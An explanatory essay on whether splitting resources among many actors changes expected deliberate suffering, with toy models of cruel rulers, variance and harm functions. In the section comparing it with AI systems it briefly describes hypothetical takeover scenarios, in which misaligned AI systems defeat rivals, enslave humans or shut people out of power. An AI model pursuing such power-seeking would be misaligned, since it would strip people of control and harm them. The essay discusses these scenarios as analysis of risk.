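# Does splitting resources among many actors lower expected deliberate suffering?

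## What is being compared, and why do people disagree about it?

Researchers in a small field study how suffering on a very large scale might come about and how to prevent it. Some people would make others suffer on purpose if they had enough power. One open question in the field is whether the world is safer from such people when one decision-maker controls everything or when many each control a part.

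Two cases with made-up numbers illustrate the comparison. In the lottery, one ruler receives all the world's resources, and there is a one-in-ten chance that this ruler is cruel. In the division, ten rulers receive a tenth each, and exactly one of them is certain to be cruel. The lottery will probably lead to no deliberate cruelty, but it could put the whole world under a cruel ruler. The division rules out that outcome but guarantees that a tenth of the world will have a cruel ruler. On the simplest assumptions, the expected harm is the same in both cases, so the disagreement is about whether those assumptions are right.

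### The terms

An *actor* is a person, group or state that decides by itself how to use its resources, and its *share* is the fraction of all usable resources that it controls. A parliament whose votes bind everyone counts as one actor, while an alliance whose members each command their own troops counts as several.

A *singleton* is a single decision-maker that no rival can resist. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Babbling on singleton governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats his definition of it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A dictator or a democratic world government could be a singleton. In a *multipolar world*, several actors hold lasting shares of resources and none can overrule the rest.

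*Deliberate suffering* is suffering that an actor creates because it wants the victims to suffer. A *cruel actor* is one that would create such suffering if able, so a person with no power can be cruel in this sense. This yes-or-no label simplifies the psychology. *What is malevolence*, another forum post, describes dark traits as a continuum and warns that treating them as yes-or-no leads to false inferences, for instance that someone who does truly altruistic things cannot also be highly malevolent. It reserves "malevolent actor" for someone with a worryingly raised probability of malevolent behaviour. The simplification matters little for comparing the lottery with the division, since one can always replace "is cruel" with "is cruel to a given degree" and average over the degrees.

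The *expected suffering* of a situation is the average amount of suffering across its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each. *Variance* measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average. Suppose a train to work takes 30 minutes every day, while the bus takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 120 minutes on the tenth. Both average 30 minutes. The train has a variance of zero. The bus has a variance of 900, which is the average of the squared differences from 30 minutes (10 minutes on a good day, 90 on the bad one). A commuter who cares only about her total travel time over a year has no reason to prefer either, but if she has a job interview in the morning, she takes the train to avoid the risk of a 120-minute trip.

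The remaining terms help describe when the lottery and the division can differ in expected suffering. The *harm function*, h(r), gives the suffering a cruel actor creates with share r. It is *linear* if doubling the share doubles the suffering, so that a tyrant over a tenth of the world does a tenth of the harm that a tyrant over all of it would do. *Weakest-link harm* reaches everyone as soon as any one actor chooses to cause it, so it is not proportional to that actor's share. For example, a single laboratory could release a disease that spreads to every country.

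Finally, the *share-weighted chance of cruelty* is the average probability that an actor is cruel, with each actor weighted by its share of resources. Suppose one actor holds 80% of all resources and has a 5% chance of being cruel, while another holds 20% and has a 30% chance. The plain average of the two probabilities is 17.5%, but the share-weighted chance is 10% because the actor more likely to be cruel holds fewer resources.

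### Suffering on purpose

*S-risks*, short for suffering risks, are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* follows a typology that sorts them by cause. An s-risk is incidental if the suffering is a side effect of pursuing another aim, agential if an intelligent being causes it intentionally, and natural if it happens without any agent's intervention, as most wild animal suffering does.

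DiGiovanni uses slavery as an example of incidental suffering. Slaveholders generally wanted labour, and their lack of moral concern for the people they enslaved let the suffering continue. He makes an exception for corporal punishment, which they did intend. Factory farming, which by 2020 killed about 70 billion land animals a year, also causes suffering that the people responsible do not seek.

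Incidental suffering may well be the larger problem, but it needs a separate analysis. An indifferent ruler might give up a harmful practice once a cheap substitute exists, whereas a cruel ruler wants the harm itself. More compassion, the usual remedy for indifference, may not reduce deliberate suffering. Tobias Baumann counts indifference among the causes of s-risks in *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, but he adds in a footnote that this is unclear for agential (deliberate) s-risks, because more compassion might also increase them.

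Two motives for deliberately causing suffering matter most, and one is sadism. A sadist wants others to suffer even without a grievance against them. DiGiovanni considers a preference for indiscriminate suffering rare among humans, though he notes that sadism tends to occur together with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Psychologists call these four traits the Dark Tetrad.

The other, much more ordinary motive is the belief that enemies or wrongdoers deserve torment. People commonly feel that those who break fundamental norms ought to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require, and hostility to an outgroup can strengthen this feeling. Because such sentiments appear throughout history, DiGiovanni doubts they are a fluke and expects them to last into the long-term future unless someone argues against them.

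It is hard to say where ordinary retribution ends and cruelty begins. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, used the word "monsters" for people who value the suffering of others for its own sake. In May 2026, a reader objected that this would condemn anyone who values justice for its own sake. The reply was that punishment in proportion to the harm done seems fair, that eternal torture for unbelief is monstrous, and that a grey area lies between them. Views in that grey area are tolerable in a juror but more worrying in someone who sets the penal code for a tenth of the world, or for all of it.

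That exchange continued an argument from the previous month. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), Habryka asked what a ruthless leader would do with unlimited power. "CEV" stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what a person would want after learning any fact they wished, growing wiser and no longer having to fight for their position. Habryka's answer was mostly reassuring. He argued that much of what looks like evil in autocrats comes from the need to stay in office, which forces a ruler to buy off cronies and crush rivals whatever he would personally prefer. In his view, most of the reason for brutality would disappear once the rivals were gone.

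Thane Ruthenis replied that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others, or enjoy having a group they may be cruel to, and that their ideal worlds might contain victims for this purpose. The two also disagreed about religious zealots. Habryka expected the wish to see sinners burn to fade in almost anyone who came to know the truth about the world. Ruthenis thought the wish might have become part of the zealot's picture of a just world, in which case it would survive the loss of belief in God. The disagreement matters because it determines who counts as a cruel actor. Many of history's tyrants would stop being dangerous once they felt safe if Habryka is right, but safety would only remove their restraints if Ruthenis is right.

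An actor that torments people to extract concessions from someone who cares about them has yet another motive. It wants the concession and would be content to get it without the suffering.

### Fewer hands or more?

People who worry about the same outcomes disagree about whether power should be spread among many actors or held by a few. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a London nonprofit whose work on s-risks continued under the name Center on Long-Term Risk, spoke plainly in favour of fewer actors. In the discussion beneath *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, someone writing for the foundation was asked which scenarios it had in mind and replied that it preferred interventions that might work across many scenarios, "such as making the future less multipolar". The other example was research on peaceful bargaining.

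But the foundation's reasons were mainly about conflict, not cruelty. In its plans, it treated conflict, especially between parties that include advanced AI systems, as one of the most important sources of s-risk. It listed hatred and sadism separately, among topics it considered very important but outside the scope of its research agenda. With fewer actors, there are fewer pairs who can clash, and a singleton has nobody to clash with. This is a good reason to expect less conflict, but it gives no reason to expect a sole ruler to be kinder than the average of many.

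Baumann comes closer to the question by listing "polarisation and divergence of values" as a risk factor. His reasons are that powerful factions may ignore the moral concerns of others, compromise becomes harder, and conflicts can escalate. He adds that strong divergence makes it more likely that some actors will have very bad values, including a wish to harm others out of hatred, sadism or vengeance.

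Baumann's claim is about how far values differ, not how many actors there are. Ten rulers may share the same outlook, and a single empire may pass from a mild heir to a vicious one. The claim also concerns whether *some* actors will be very bad, not how much they would control, so it isn't an argument against dividing power. Baumann doesn't fully separate the single-ruler world from the many-ruler world. He expects many actors with different goals to persist for a long time, perhaps a very long time, and he points out that even if a singleton eventually emerges, the actors of the earlier multipolar world will have shaped it.

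*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes a blunter case for concentrating power over artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that putting very powerful AI into more hands makes it more likely that one owner will be "vicious enough" to use it in extremely destructive ways. This counts against division only if an owner with a small share can do damage far out of proportion to that share. That is easy to believe for weapons of mass destruction, but less obvious for torment, which usually requires keeping victims alive and under control.

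The opposing worry is that a singleton makes everything depend on how one actor turns out. When one state among many turns bad, its neighbours may remain decent and people can sometimes flee to them, but a singleton would leave nowhere to flee. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* supports this worry with a "very rough" guess that between 5% and 50% of people would go on hurting others for non-strategic reasons even after they felt perfectly secure. It concludes that a group is a safer choice than an individual. The group's kind members might choose good things for everyone, while the callous ones might not care so long as others left them alone.

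That is a reason to prefer many people to one person, but not a reason to split the world's resources among them. A group that pools its wishes into a single decision is one actor, and if nobody can resist it, it is a singleton. Its kind members protect potential victims because they have a say over how all the resources are used. If the resources were divided, each member would control only their own share, and the cruel member could do as they liked with theirs.

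Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* says that moral diversity has costs as well as benefits, and that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. Both camps can use the second point, because having fewer value systems in power lowers the chance that one of them is cruel but also leaves fewer parties with whom anyone could strike a moral bargain.

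Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. People who focus on the chance that *some* cruel actor will hold power have reason to fear division, because each additional ruler could be a cruel one, while those who focus on the worst possible outcome have reason to fear concentration. Expected suffering depends on both the probability of cruelty and its extent, and neither group has usually calculated it.

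### A thin literature

Most of the writing on this question consists of essays, forum posts and replies to them, and the numbers in it are guesses. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* gives a figure of 5% to 50%, and one reader countered that around 1% of people would have more sadism than empathy once free of all pressure. Habryka put the chance that Putin has an active preference for torture at about 3%. These figures do not all describe the same trait. Habryka was also comparing a future under a bad ruler with an empty universe or one controlled by inhuman values. He did not address the question at issue here, which is whether ten such rulers would be better than one.

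*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay by Brian Tomasik on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, contains the argument most similar to the equal-expectation argument. Tomasik imagines a dispute between animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. If total victory is worth 100 and the two sides fight for it, each has an expected value of 50. If they agree to remove the suffering animals that the ecologists value least and keep some copies of everything, each side might get 60 with certainty.

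Tomasik's example makes the familiar comparison between a gamble on controlling everything and a guaranteed share, but it concerns values in general and includes no cruel party. The guaranteed share is better only because each side gives up what it cares about least. Such a bargain is harder to imagine when one side wants the other to be in pain.

No known source, including Baumann's essay on risk factors, contains the equal-expectation argument about cruelty in exactly the form of the lottery and the division. Lukas Gloor and Magnus Vinding have both written at length on preventing extreme suffering, and either may have made the point somewhere. It is safest to treat the argument as simple arithmetic that anyone could write down, and to judge it by its assumptions.

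## Why does splitting leave expected suffering unchanged in the simplest case?

Let H be the suffering a cruel actor would create if it controlled all the world's resources. If harm is proportional to resources, a cruel actor with a share r of them creates rH. The percentages in the examples are illustrations, not estimates of how common cruelty is.

### Exactly one cruel candidate

Suppose there are n candidates for power and exactly one of them is cruel, but nobody can tell which. In the lottery, a random draw hands everything to one candidate. The cruel one wins with probability 1/n and creates H, while any other winner creates no deliberate suffering. The expected suffering is

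(1/n) × H + (1 − 1/n) × 0 = H/n.

If the resources are split, each candidate receives a share of 1/n. The cruel one creates H/n of suffering and the others create none, so the total is again H/n, this time for certain. With ten candidates, expected suffering is 0.1H under either arrangement.

The result also holds for unequal shares. If three candidates receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the world, and the cruel one is equally likely to be any of them, the suffering is 0.5H, 0.3H or 0.2H. The average is H/3, the same as if one of the three had won sole power in a random draw. The two averages would differ if the cruel candidate were better than the others at getting the largest share or at rigging the draw.

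In the simplest case, a potential victim faces the same risk under one ruler as under ten. Consider a child who is equally likely to be born in any of ten regions with equal resources and populations. If one ruler governs all ten regions and has a 10% chance of being cruel, the child has a 10% chance of being born under a cruel ruler. If ten rulers govern one region each and one of them is cruel, the child's chance of being born in that ruler's region is also 10%.

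### Any number of cruel rulers

In reality, all the candidates might be decent, or several might be cruel. A more flexible model allows for this by giving each actor a probability p of being cruel.

A sole ruler then creates H with probability p, so the expected suffering is pH. With n equal rulers, each one creates H/n with probability p and therefore adds pH/n to the average. Adding up the n contributions gives

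n × p × H/n = pH.

The number of rulers cancels out. Two rulers, ten or a thousand all give the same average as one.

This might seem to require that the rulers' characters have nothing to do with one another, but it doesn't. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, even when the things being summed depend on each other. Mathematicians call this the linearity of expectation. Two rulers with half the world each, and a 10% chance of cruelty each, are enough to check it:

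| How the rulers' values are related | Both cruel | Exactly one cruel | Neither cruel | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 18% | 81% | 0.01H + 0.18 × 0.5H = 0.1H |
| Always alike | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.10H + 0 = 0.1H |
| Never both cruel | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0 + 0.20 × 0.5H = 0.1H |

Two brothers raised in the same violent creed might be an example of the middle row. They are more likely than two strangers to both be cruel, but also more likely to both be decent, and these effects cancel out in the average.

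The actors may also differ in how likely they are to be cruel. If actor 1 has share r₁ and probability p₁, actor 2 has r₂ and p₂, and so on, the expected suffering is

H × (r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + rₙpₙ).

The sum in brackets is the share-weighted chance of cruelty. It was 10% in the earlier example of two actors with 80% and 20% of all resources, so expected suffering there is 0.1H. If the two swap shares, so that the actor with a 30% chance of being cruel holds 80%, expected suffering rises to 0.25H, even though there are still two actors and each is as likely to be cruel as before. In this model, changing the number of actors matters only if it also changes the share of resources held by those more likely to be cruel.

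*Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists the number of agents, and how well they preserve their capacity to control the long-term future, separately from the relative power of sadism among the factors behind s-risks. The post defines sadism broadly, as any intrinsic preference for more suffering, including the wish to see people suffer because they deserve it. "The relative power of sadism" is therefore close in meaning to the share-weighted chance of cruelty.

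### Ten rulers with a 10% chance each

Although the average stays the same, the range of likely outcomes changes a great deal. With p = 10% and a sole ruler, there are only two possibilities: a 90% chance of no deliberate suffering and a 10% chance of H. With ten equal rulers whose characters are independent, the possibilities are:

| Number of cruel rulers | Probability | Suffering |
|---|---|---|
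| 0 | 34.9% | 0 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 0.1H |
| 2 | 19.4% | 0.2H |
| 3 | 5.7% | 0.3H |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.4H |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 0.5H or more |

Splitting leaves the average at 0.1H but lowers the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, by about two thirds. With a sole ruler, suffering has a 0.1 probability of being H, which is 0.9H above the average, and a 0.9 probability of being zero, which is 0.1H below it. The variance is therefore 0.1 × 0.81H² + 0.9 × 0.01H² = 0.09H², and the standard deviation is 0.30H. With ten independent rulers, each contributes a variance of 0.09 × (H/10)² = 0.0009H². The variances of independent quantities add, so the total is 0.009H² and the standard deviation is about 0.095H.

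Meanwhile, the chance that at least one ruler is cruel goes up. Each ruler is decent with probability 1 − p, so n independent rulers are all decent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one cruel ruler is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 10%, this is 10% with one ruler, 19% with two, about 65% with ten and above 99.99% with a hundred.

Splitting the world equally among ten rulers raises the probability of at least one cruel ruler from 10% to 65%, but each cruel ruler then has only a tenth of the world. When at least one of the ten is cruel, the average suffering is about 0.15H, compared with H when a sole ruler is cruel. Having at least one cruel ruler is therefore about 6.5 times as likely but about 6.5 times less severe, and expected suffering is still roughly 0.1H (65% of 0.15H). The probability of at least one cruel ruler would be the right measure if a single cruel ruler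 could harm everyone regardless of share.

Supporters of division can also mislead by citing a single number. Going from one ruler to ten independent ones cuts the chance that cruel rulers control the entire world from one in ten to one in ten billion, and the chance that they control more than half of it from one in ten to about one in 6,800. Neither figure includes the intermediate outcomes that division makes common, such as the 39% chance that exactly one region has a cruel ruler.

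Counting rulers is also a poor guide to how much division narrows the spread, because some rulers may hold far more than others. If the actors are independent and each is cruel with probability p, the variance is

H² × p(1 − p) × (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²).

The formula follows from the same steps as the calculation for ten rulers. If we count a cruel actor as 1 and any other actor as 0, the variance for each actor is p(1 − p). Multiplying by rH to get the actor's harm multiplies the variance by r²H², and the variances of all the actors then add. The sum of squared shares is 1 when one actor has everything and falls to 1/n when n actors have equal shares. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration.

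If one of ten actors holds 70% of the resources and the other nine split the rest equally, the sum of squared shares is 0.49 + 9 × (1/30)² = 0.50, the same as for two equal actors. With p = 10%, the standard deviation is about 0.21H, which is closer to the 0.30H of a sole ruler than to the 0.095H of ten equal actors. The chance of at least one cruel actor is still 65%, because it depends on the number of actors and not on their shares.

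If the actors' values are positively correlated, perhaps because they share a religion or copy one another, cruel actors tend to appear together, and splitting reduces the variance by less than the formula gives. In the extreme case where either all ten are cruel or none is, the standard deviation stays at 0.30H, the same as with one ruler.

### The same comparison with AI systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein made nearly the same comparison in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligent AI system or several will shape the future. They did not conclude that the number of systems makes no difference.

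Their thought experiment supposes that each new AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match those of humanity. In a unipolar outcome, one superintelligent system defeats all the others, and there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. In a multipolar outcome, a large population of systems coordinate and compete, and by the law of large numbers about 10% of them are aligned. These outcomes resemble the lottery and the division, except that the rare type here is the good one.

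Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the large population would probably be better for people. A tenth of the systems would act as humanity's advocates, and enough advocates might let humanity survive even if most systems were unaligned. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

The percentages alone don't favor either outcome. Suppose we score each outcome by the fraction of the world run in people's interest. The unipolar outcome has a 10% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, so its average score is 0.1. In the multipolar outcome, if every system only runs its own share, a tenth of the world is run in people's interest, so the score is also 0.1.

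The two scores differ only if the aligned systems can help people outside their own tenth. If, for example, they could bargain for the decent treatment of people in another three tenths of the world, the multipolar score would be 0.4. The additional 0.3 comes from bargaining between systems, which can't happen in the unipolar outcome because an unaligned sole ruler has no aligned rival to bargain with.

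Interaction can also make things worse. If the systems fought a war that ruined the aligned tenth as well, the score would fall to zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people could become civilian casualties of long and pointless wars between AI systems. They tentatively prefer many systems, provided persistent conflict is rare, but allow that gambling on a single system might be safer if such conflict were likely enough.

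The law-of-large-numbers step also requires the systems to be reasonably independent. If every developer used the same flawed training method, all the systems might be unaligned, and having many of them would give no protection. More variety would make the aligned fraction more predictable but might also shrink it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that a more varied population could be harder to align, since one strategy might not work for every system.

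Their argument is also easier to make for survival than for suffering. Humanity survives as long as people live on somewhere, so protecting a tenth of the world might be enough, but suffering in the other nine tenths counts in full towards expected suffering. In a footnote, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein include extreme suffering among the threats that conflict between many systems might pose, but their thought experiment is about humanity's chance of surviving.

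In the worst case described in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), several AIs rule the globe and keep humans as slaves for as long as the humans are useful, probably treating them cruelly. The paper still considers competition among AIs safer than rule by one, because if one of several competing AIs tried to exterminate humanity, it would probably fail. If its rivals prevented the extermination but left the slavery in place, they would save lives but could prolong the suffering.

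Powerful rivals don't automatically protect the weak either. Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that many misaligned systems could shut humans out of power just as one could. He compares humans in that position to chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution rules it. Division protects potential victims only if at least one powerful actor cares about them or has some use for their wellbeing.

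*The Polarity Problem* seems never to have been published in a journal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote it for a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and posted the draft to invite comments. The Center's profile page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists the paper without a publication venue, although it names *AI & Society* as the journal for another paper the two wrote together. Readers can check the simple thought experiment themselves, but the claim that an aligned minority would protect people is a judgement rather than a result of the paper's models, which cover how likely a multipolar outcome is but not how well people would fare in one.

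### The five assumptions

The lottery and the division have the same expected suffering if four assumptions hold. A fifth is needed to conclude that they are equally bad.

1. Harm is linear and stays within the cruel actor's own share. If a larger share allowed disproportionately more harm, division would lower the average. If a small share were enough to harm everyone, division would raise it.

2. Dividing power leaves the share-weighted chance of cruelty unchanged. This would be false if, for example, the struggle to become sole ruler favoured crueller people than the struggle to become one ruler among ten. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* gives a reason to expect such links. It suggests that sadism may go together with traits that reduce the number of agents who keep long-term control, so that reducing the power of sadists could also leave more agents in the world.

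3. The actors do not affect one another's treatment of potential victims. Nobody rescues the people under a cruel neighbour, threatens that neighbour or pays it to stop, and nobody becomes crueller through war or imitation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop this assumption when they let the aligned minority act on behalf of people elsewhere.

4. Shares stay fixed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers it possible that fanatics will permanently control a substantial fraction of the universe, perhaps using superintelligent AI to entrench their rule. It also considers their complete victory or defeat, and in those cases the starting shares do not last. Suppose a cruel actor with a tenth of the world has a 20% chance of conquering the rest and otherwise keeps what it has. The expected suffering is then 0.2 × H + 0.8 × 0.1H = 0.28H, almost three times the original figure. Conquest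 would leave the average alone only if the cruel actor were as likely to lose ground as to gain it, in the sense that its expected share remained a tenth.

5. The person comparing the two situations is neutral about risk. She regards a certainty of 0.1H as exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance of H. Someone who would accept a somewhat higher average to avoid any chance of H can prefer the division even when the other four assumptions hold.

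## Does suffering grow in proportion to what a cruel actor controls?

The equal-expectation result assumed that harm is proportional to resources, but harm could grow faster or more slowly than that. A small tyrant might lack the means for the worst cruelties, or he might need only a fraction of what he has to do everything he wants. This section varies only the shape of the harm function h(r) and keeps the other assumptions, including the one that harm never spreads beyond the cruel actor's own share.

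### The test

Let p again be each ruler's chance of being cruel. For any harm function, expected suffering is p × h(1) with a sole ruler and n × p × h(1/n) with n equal rulers. Both totals contain p, so it has no effect on which is larger. Splitting lowers expected suffering exactly when

n × h(1/n) < h(1).

Splitting resources equally among n rulers lowers expected suffering only if n cruel rulers would together do less harm than one cruel ruler of everything. Suppose a cruel ruler of a tenth of the world would create 5% of the suffering that a cruel ruler of the whole would. Ten of them would create 50%, so splitting the world ten ways halves expected suffering. If each would create 20%, splitting doubles it. Both results hold whether cruelty is common or rare.

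The test also compares harm per unit of resources, h(r)/r. For a share of 1/n, this ratio equals n × h(1/n), the left side of the test. So splitting helps if a cruel actor with a small share causes less suffering per unit than a sole ruler would.

Harm is a *convex* function of resources if each extra slice of resources adds at least as much harm as the slice before it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is never less than its value at the average. A cruel candidate for power receives everything with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing in the lottery, but receives 1/n for certain in the division. The average share is the same, so if harm is convex, the average harm in the lottery, h(1)/n, is at least as large as the certain harm in the division, h(1/n), and splitting does not raise expected suffering. If each extra slice instead adds less harm than the one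 before (a *concave* function), the inequality reverses and splitting raises expected suffering.

Convexity is a stronger condition than the test requires, because the test compares only two points on the curve. Suppose a tyrant could do no harm with less than half the world, and could do no more harm by holding more than half. That curve jumps at one half and then stays flat, so it isn't convex, yet ten such tyrants with a tenth each would do no harm.

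### Four possible shapes

The following harm functions are illustrations, not estimates. Each row compares ten equal rulers with one.

| Harm function | Harm by a cruel ruler of a tenth, relative to a cruel sole ruler | Expected suffering with ten rulers, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| h(r) = r², so doubling the share quadruples the harm | 1% | 0.1 times |
| h(r) = √r, so quadrupling the share doubles the harm | 31.6% | 3.2 times |
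| Fixed cost: the first 5% of all resources yield no suffering, and the rest yield it in proportion | 5.3% | 0.53 times |
| Satiation: harm is proportional until the actor has used 1% of all resources, then stops growing | 100% | 10 times |

In the fixed-cost case, a sole ruler spends the 5% once and has 95% of the world's resources left for cruelty. Ten rulers with equal shares would each spend 5% and have 5% left. If all ten are cruel, they have 50% left between them, about 53% of what the sole ruler has. Two rulers would have 90% left between them, so the first split hardly helps, while twenty rulers would have nothing left.

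In the satiation case, a cruel sole ruler uses 1% of the world's resources for cruelty and then stops. A cruel ruler who controls a tenth of the world can still use that much, and so cause the same suffering. If ten rulers each control a tenth and each has a 10% chance of being cruel, together they cause as much suffering on average as a sole ruler who is certain to be cruel.

Unequal shares weaken these effects. In the earlier example, one of ten actors holds 70% and the other nine split the rest equally. If h(r) = r², expected suffering is proportional to the sum of squared shares, which is 0.50 here, so division halves expected suffering, whereas ten equal shares would cut it to a tenth. If h(r) = √r, division multiplies expected suffering by about 2.5, compared with 3.2 for equal shares.

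The number of actors need not push expected suffering in one direction throughout. Suppose a cruel actor must spend 5% of all resources before it can do any harm and is satisfied after spending another 1%. Relative to a sole ruler, expected suffering is then:

| Equal rulers | 1 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering | 1 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

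With up to sixteen rulers, each controls at least the full 6%, so each additional ruler is another possible source of the same harm. With more than sixteen, each share is too small to satisfy a cruel ruler, and at twenty it only just covers the fixed cost. Harm per unit of resources peaks at a share of 6%, so the worst number of rulers is near 1/0.06, between 16 and 17. In such a world, someone who had seen expected suffering rise with every split might conclude that division is dangerous, even though further division would soon remove the danger.

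### Means and overheads

The main reason to expect harm to grow faster than a cruel actor's resources is that some cruelties have large upfront costs. A ruler who wants to keep a large population in torment needs surveillance, prisons, loyal guards and perhaps technology that takes decades to develop. Much of this costs the same whether there are a thousand victims or a billion. Later prisons also cost less per victim, because the ruler can reuse the design and methods of the first.

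These resource requirements matter to the comparison only if they are large relative to a share of 1/n, and they are tiny for cruelty as states have practised it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts North Korea's economic output at $30 billion, about a thousandth of that of the United States. That has been enough to run a network of political prison camps with forced labour, torture and summary executions, and to keep most of a population of 26 million in misery. A ruler with a tenth of the world's resources would have far more than that.

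Future methods might require far more resources, but a small regime can avoid part of the expense. Fanatical regimes have obtained advanced weapons by allowing isolated areas of practical, non-ideological research and by stealing technology from more open societies. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons despite severe economic inefficiency. A fanatical singleton would have no open society to steal from, and dogma might slow its research, as when Nazi Germany rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". This is a small reason to expect less harm per unit of resources from a singleton.

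Defence is another overhead, because a ruler with rivals must devote some resources to protection and a singleton need not. If ten equal rulers each devoted 25% of their resources to defence, and harm were proportional to what remained, expected suffering would be 75% of its level under a sole ruler. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that North Korea probably spends about 25% of its output on its military and nuclear programme, compared with less than 2% in many European countries for much of the recent past. At 2%, the reduction in suffering would be negligible. Defence could also require few resources if future technology, or the distances involved in settling space, favoured defenders.

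Defence spending reduces deliberate suffering only if it takes resources that a ruler would otherwise have spent on cruelty. A cruel ruler chooses what to cut, and ordinary people's food seems to go first. North Korea has kept both its weapons programme and its prison camps while many of its people go hungry. A singleton would also have to spend on security, because it would still need to control its own subjects.

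Emigration is another reason to think small tyrannies do less harm per unit of resources they control. Some of a small tyrant's intended victims escape across the border, as many Jewish scientists did from Nazi Germany before the war. But the most oppressive regimes, including wartime Nazi Germany and modern North Korea, have stopped people from leaving, so emigration does the least to reduce suffering under the cruelest regimes.

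### How much cruelty is enough?

The distinction between easily satisfied and resource-hungry preferences comes from a debate about conflict between people and machines. Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI system reasons to acquire resources. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined when a system indifferent to people would actually fight them for those resources. He compares what the system expects from cooperation with what it expects from aggression, which could succeed or fail. A system that wants little has little to gain from total victory, so a modest share offered in peace may be enough. He suggests that if nobody can make AI systems robustly safe, building ones whose demands people could easily satisfy might still reduce the danger. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*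 similarly proposes that developers consider satisfying an AI system's preferences when doing so takes few resources and stays within safety limits, because refusing would needlessly turn the system into an adversary.

Small appetites therefore help with bargaining, but they make it worse to divide power among actors who might be cruel. A sadist who wants a palace full of victims needs only a tiny share of the world's resources. Giving the sadist control of everything would add little suffering, while adding more rulers would create more chances for someone to build such a palace.

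*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites Shulman in arguing that moral preferences tend to demand more resources than selfish ones. It suggests that most people would, from a selfish point of view, be happy with "only a galaxy or two", and some with a single solar system. Most egoists don't care about uncolonised galaxies, but fanatics might want to arrange every atom according to their ideology, and perhaps no punishment would be severe enough to satisfy them. The essay cites Hitler's thousand-year Reich, the global caliphate ISIS sought and the communist vision of world revolution as signs of unusually large ambition.

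If this is right, the two motives for deliberate suffering correspond roughly to different harm functions, with an egoistic sadist's flattening early and a fanatic's continuing to rise. In a universe with billions of reachable galaxies, a sadist content with one galaxy would need far less than the 1% used in the table. Expected suffering from such sadists could therefore rise in proportion to the number of rulers until there were billions.

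However, the examples of fanatical ambition involve a wish to rule everything, which differs from a wish to fill everything with pain. A zealot might want the whole universe for a paradise of believers and only a small corner of it for punishing the damned. The zealot's desire for resources would be unlimited, but the harm function would be nearly flat. By contrast, an egoist's pleasure in domination might depend on always having more people beneath him. No one has measured how the desire to inflict suffering changes when someone gains vastly more resources, so the link between fanaticism and a steadily rising harm function is a conjecture.

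If the shape of the harm function is uncertain, one can average the possible functions and apply the test to the average, because the test adds up harm. The calculation gives most weight to whichever type of actor would do the most damage. Suppose half of all cruel actors are satisfied with 1% of the world and the other half do harm in proportion to everything they hold. Measured in units of H, a cruel sole ruler creates on average 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505. Ten cruel rulers with equal shares create 10 × (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55. Splitting multiplies the harm from easily satisfied actors by ten but raises the total by only 9%.

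Easily satisfied cruel actors have the larger effect on expected suffering only if they greatly outnumber those who would never have enough. If they made up 99% of cruel actors, moving from one ruler to ten would raise expected suffering about 5.5 times. Knowing how many people have a cruel streak is therefore little help in predicting the effect of dividing resources unless one also knows how many of them would never have enough.

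### Can a tyrant run out of victims?

Harm often grows in proportion to the territory a persecutor rules, even when the persecutor hates one particular group and might seem satiated once every member is in a camp. If the group is spread evenly over ten regions, the ruler of one region can reach a tenth of them and the ruler of all ten can reach everyone. If the group all live in one region and the persecutor is equally likely to rule any of the ten, the average harm is again a tenth of what a sole ruler would do.

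If the supply of victims is limited and a small ruler can obtain as many as a large one, suffering grows less than in proportion to a ruler's resources. Copying victims would make this possible. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recounts that the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of making Hitler suffer in ways that resemble hell. A ruler with the same wish would need few resources to fulfil it, given the speculative technology to create a conscious simulation of a hated person. Ten such rulers could make ten simulations, while one ruler with ten times the resources might be content with one.

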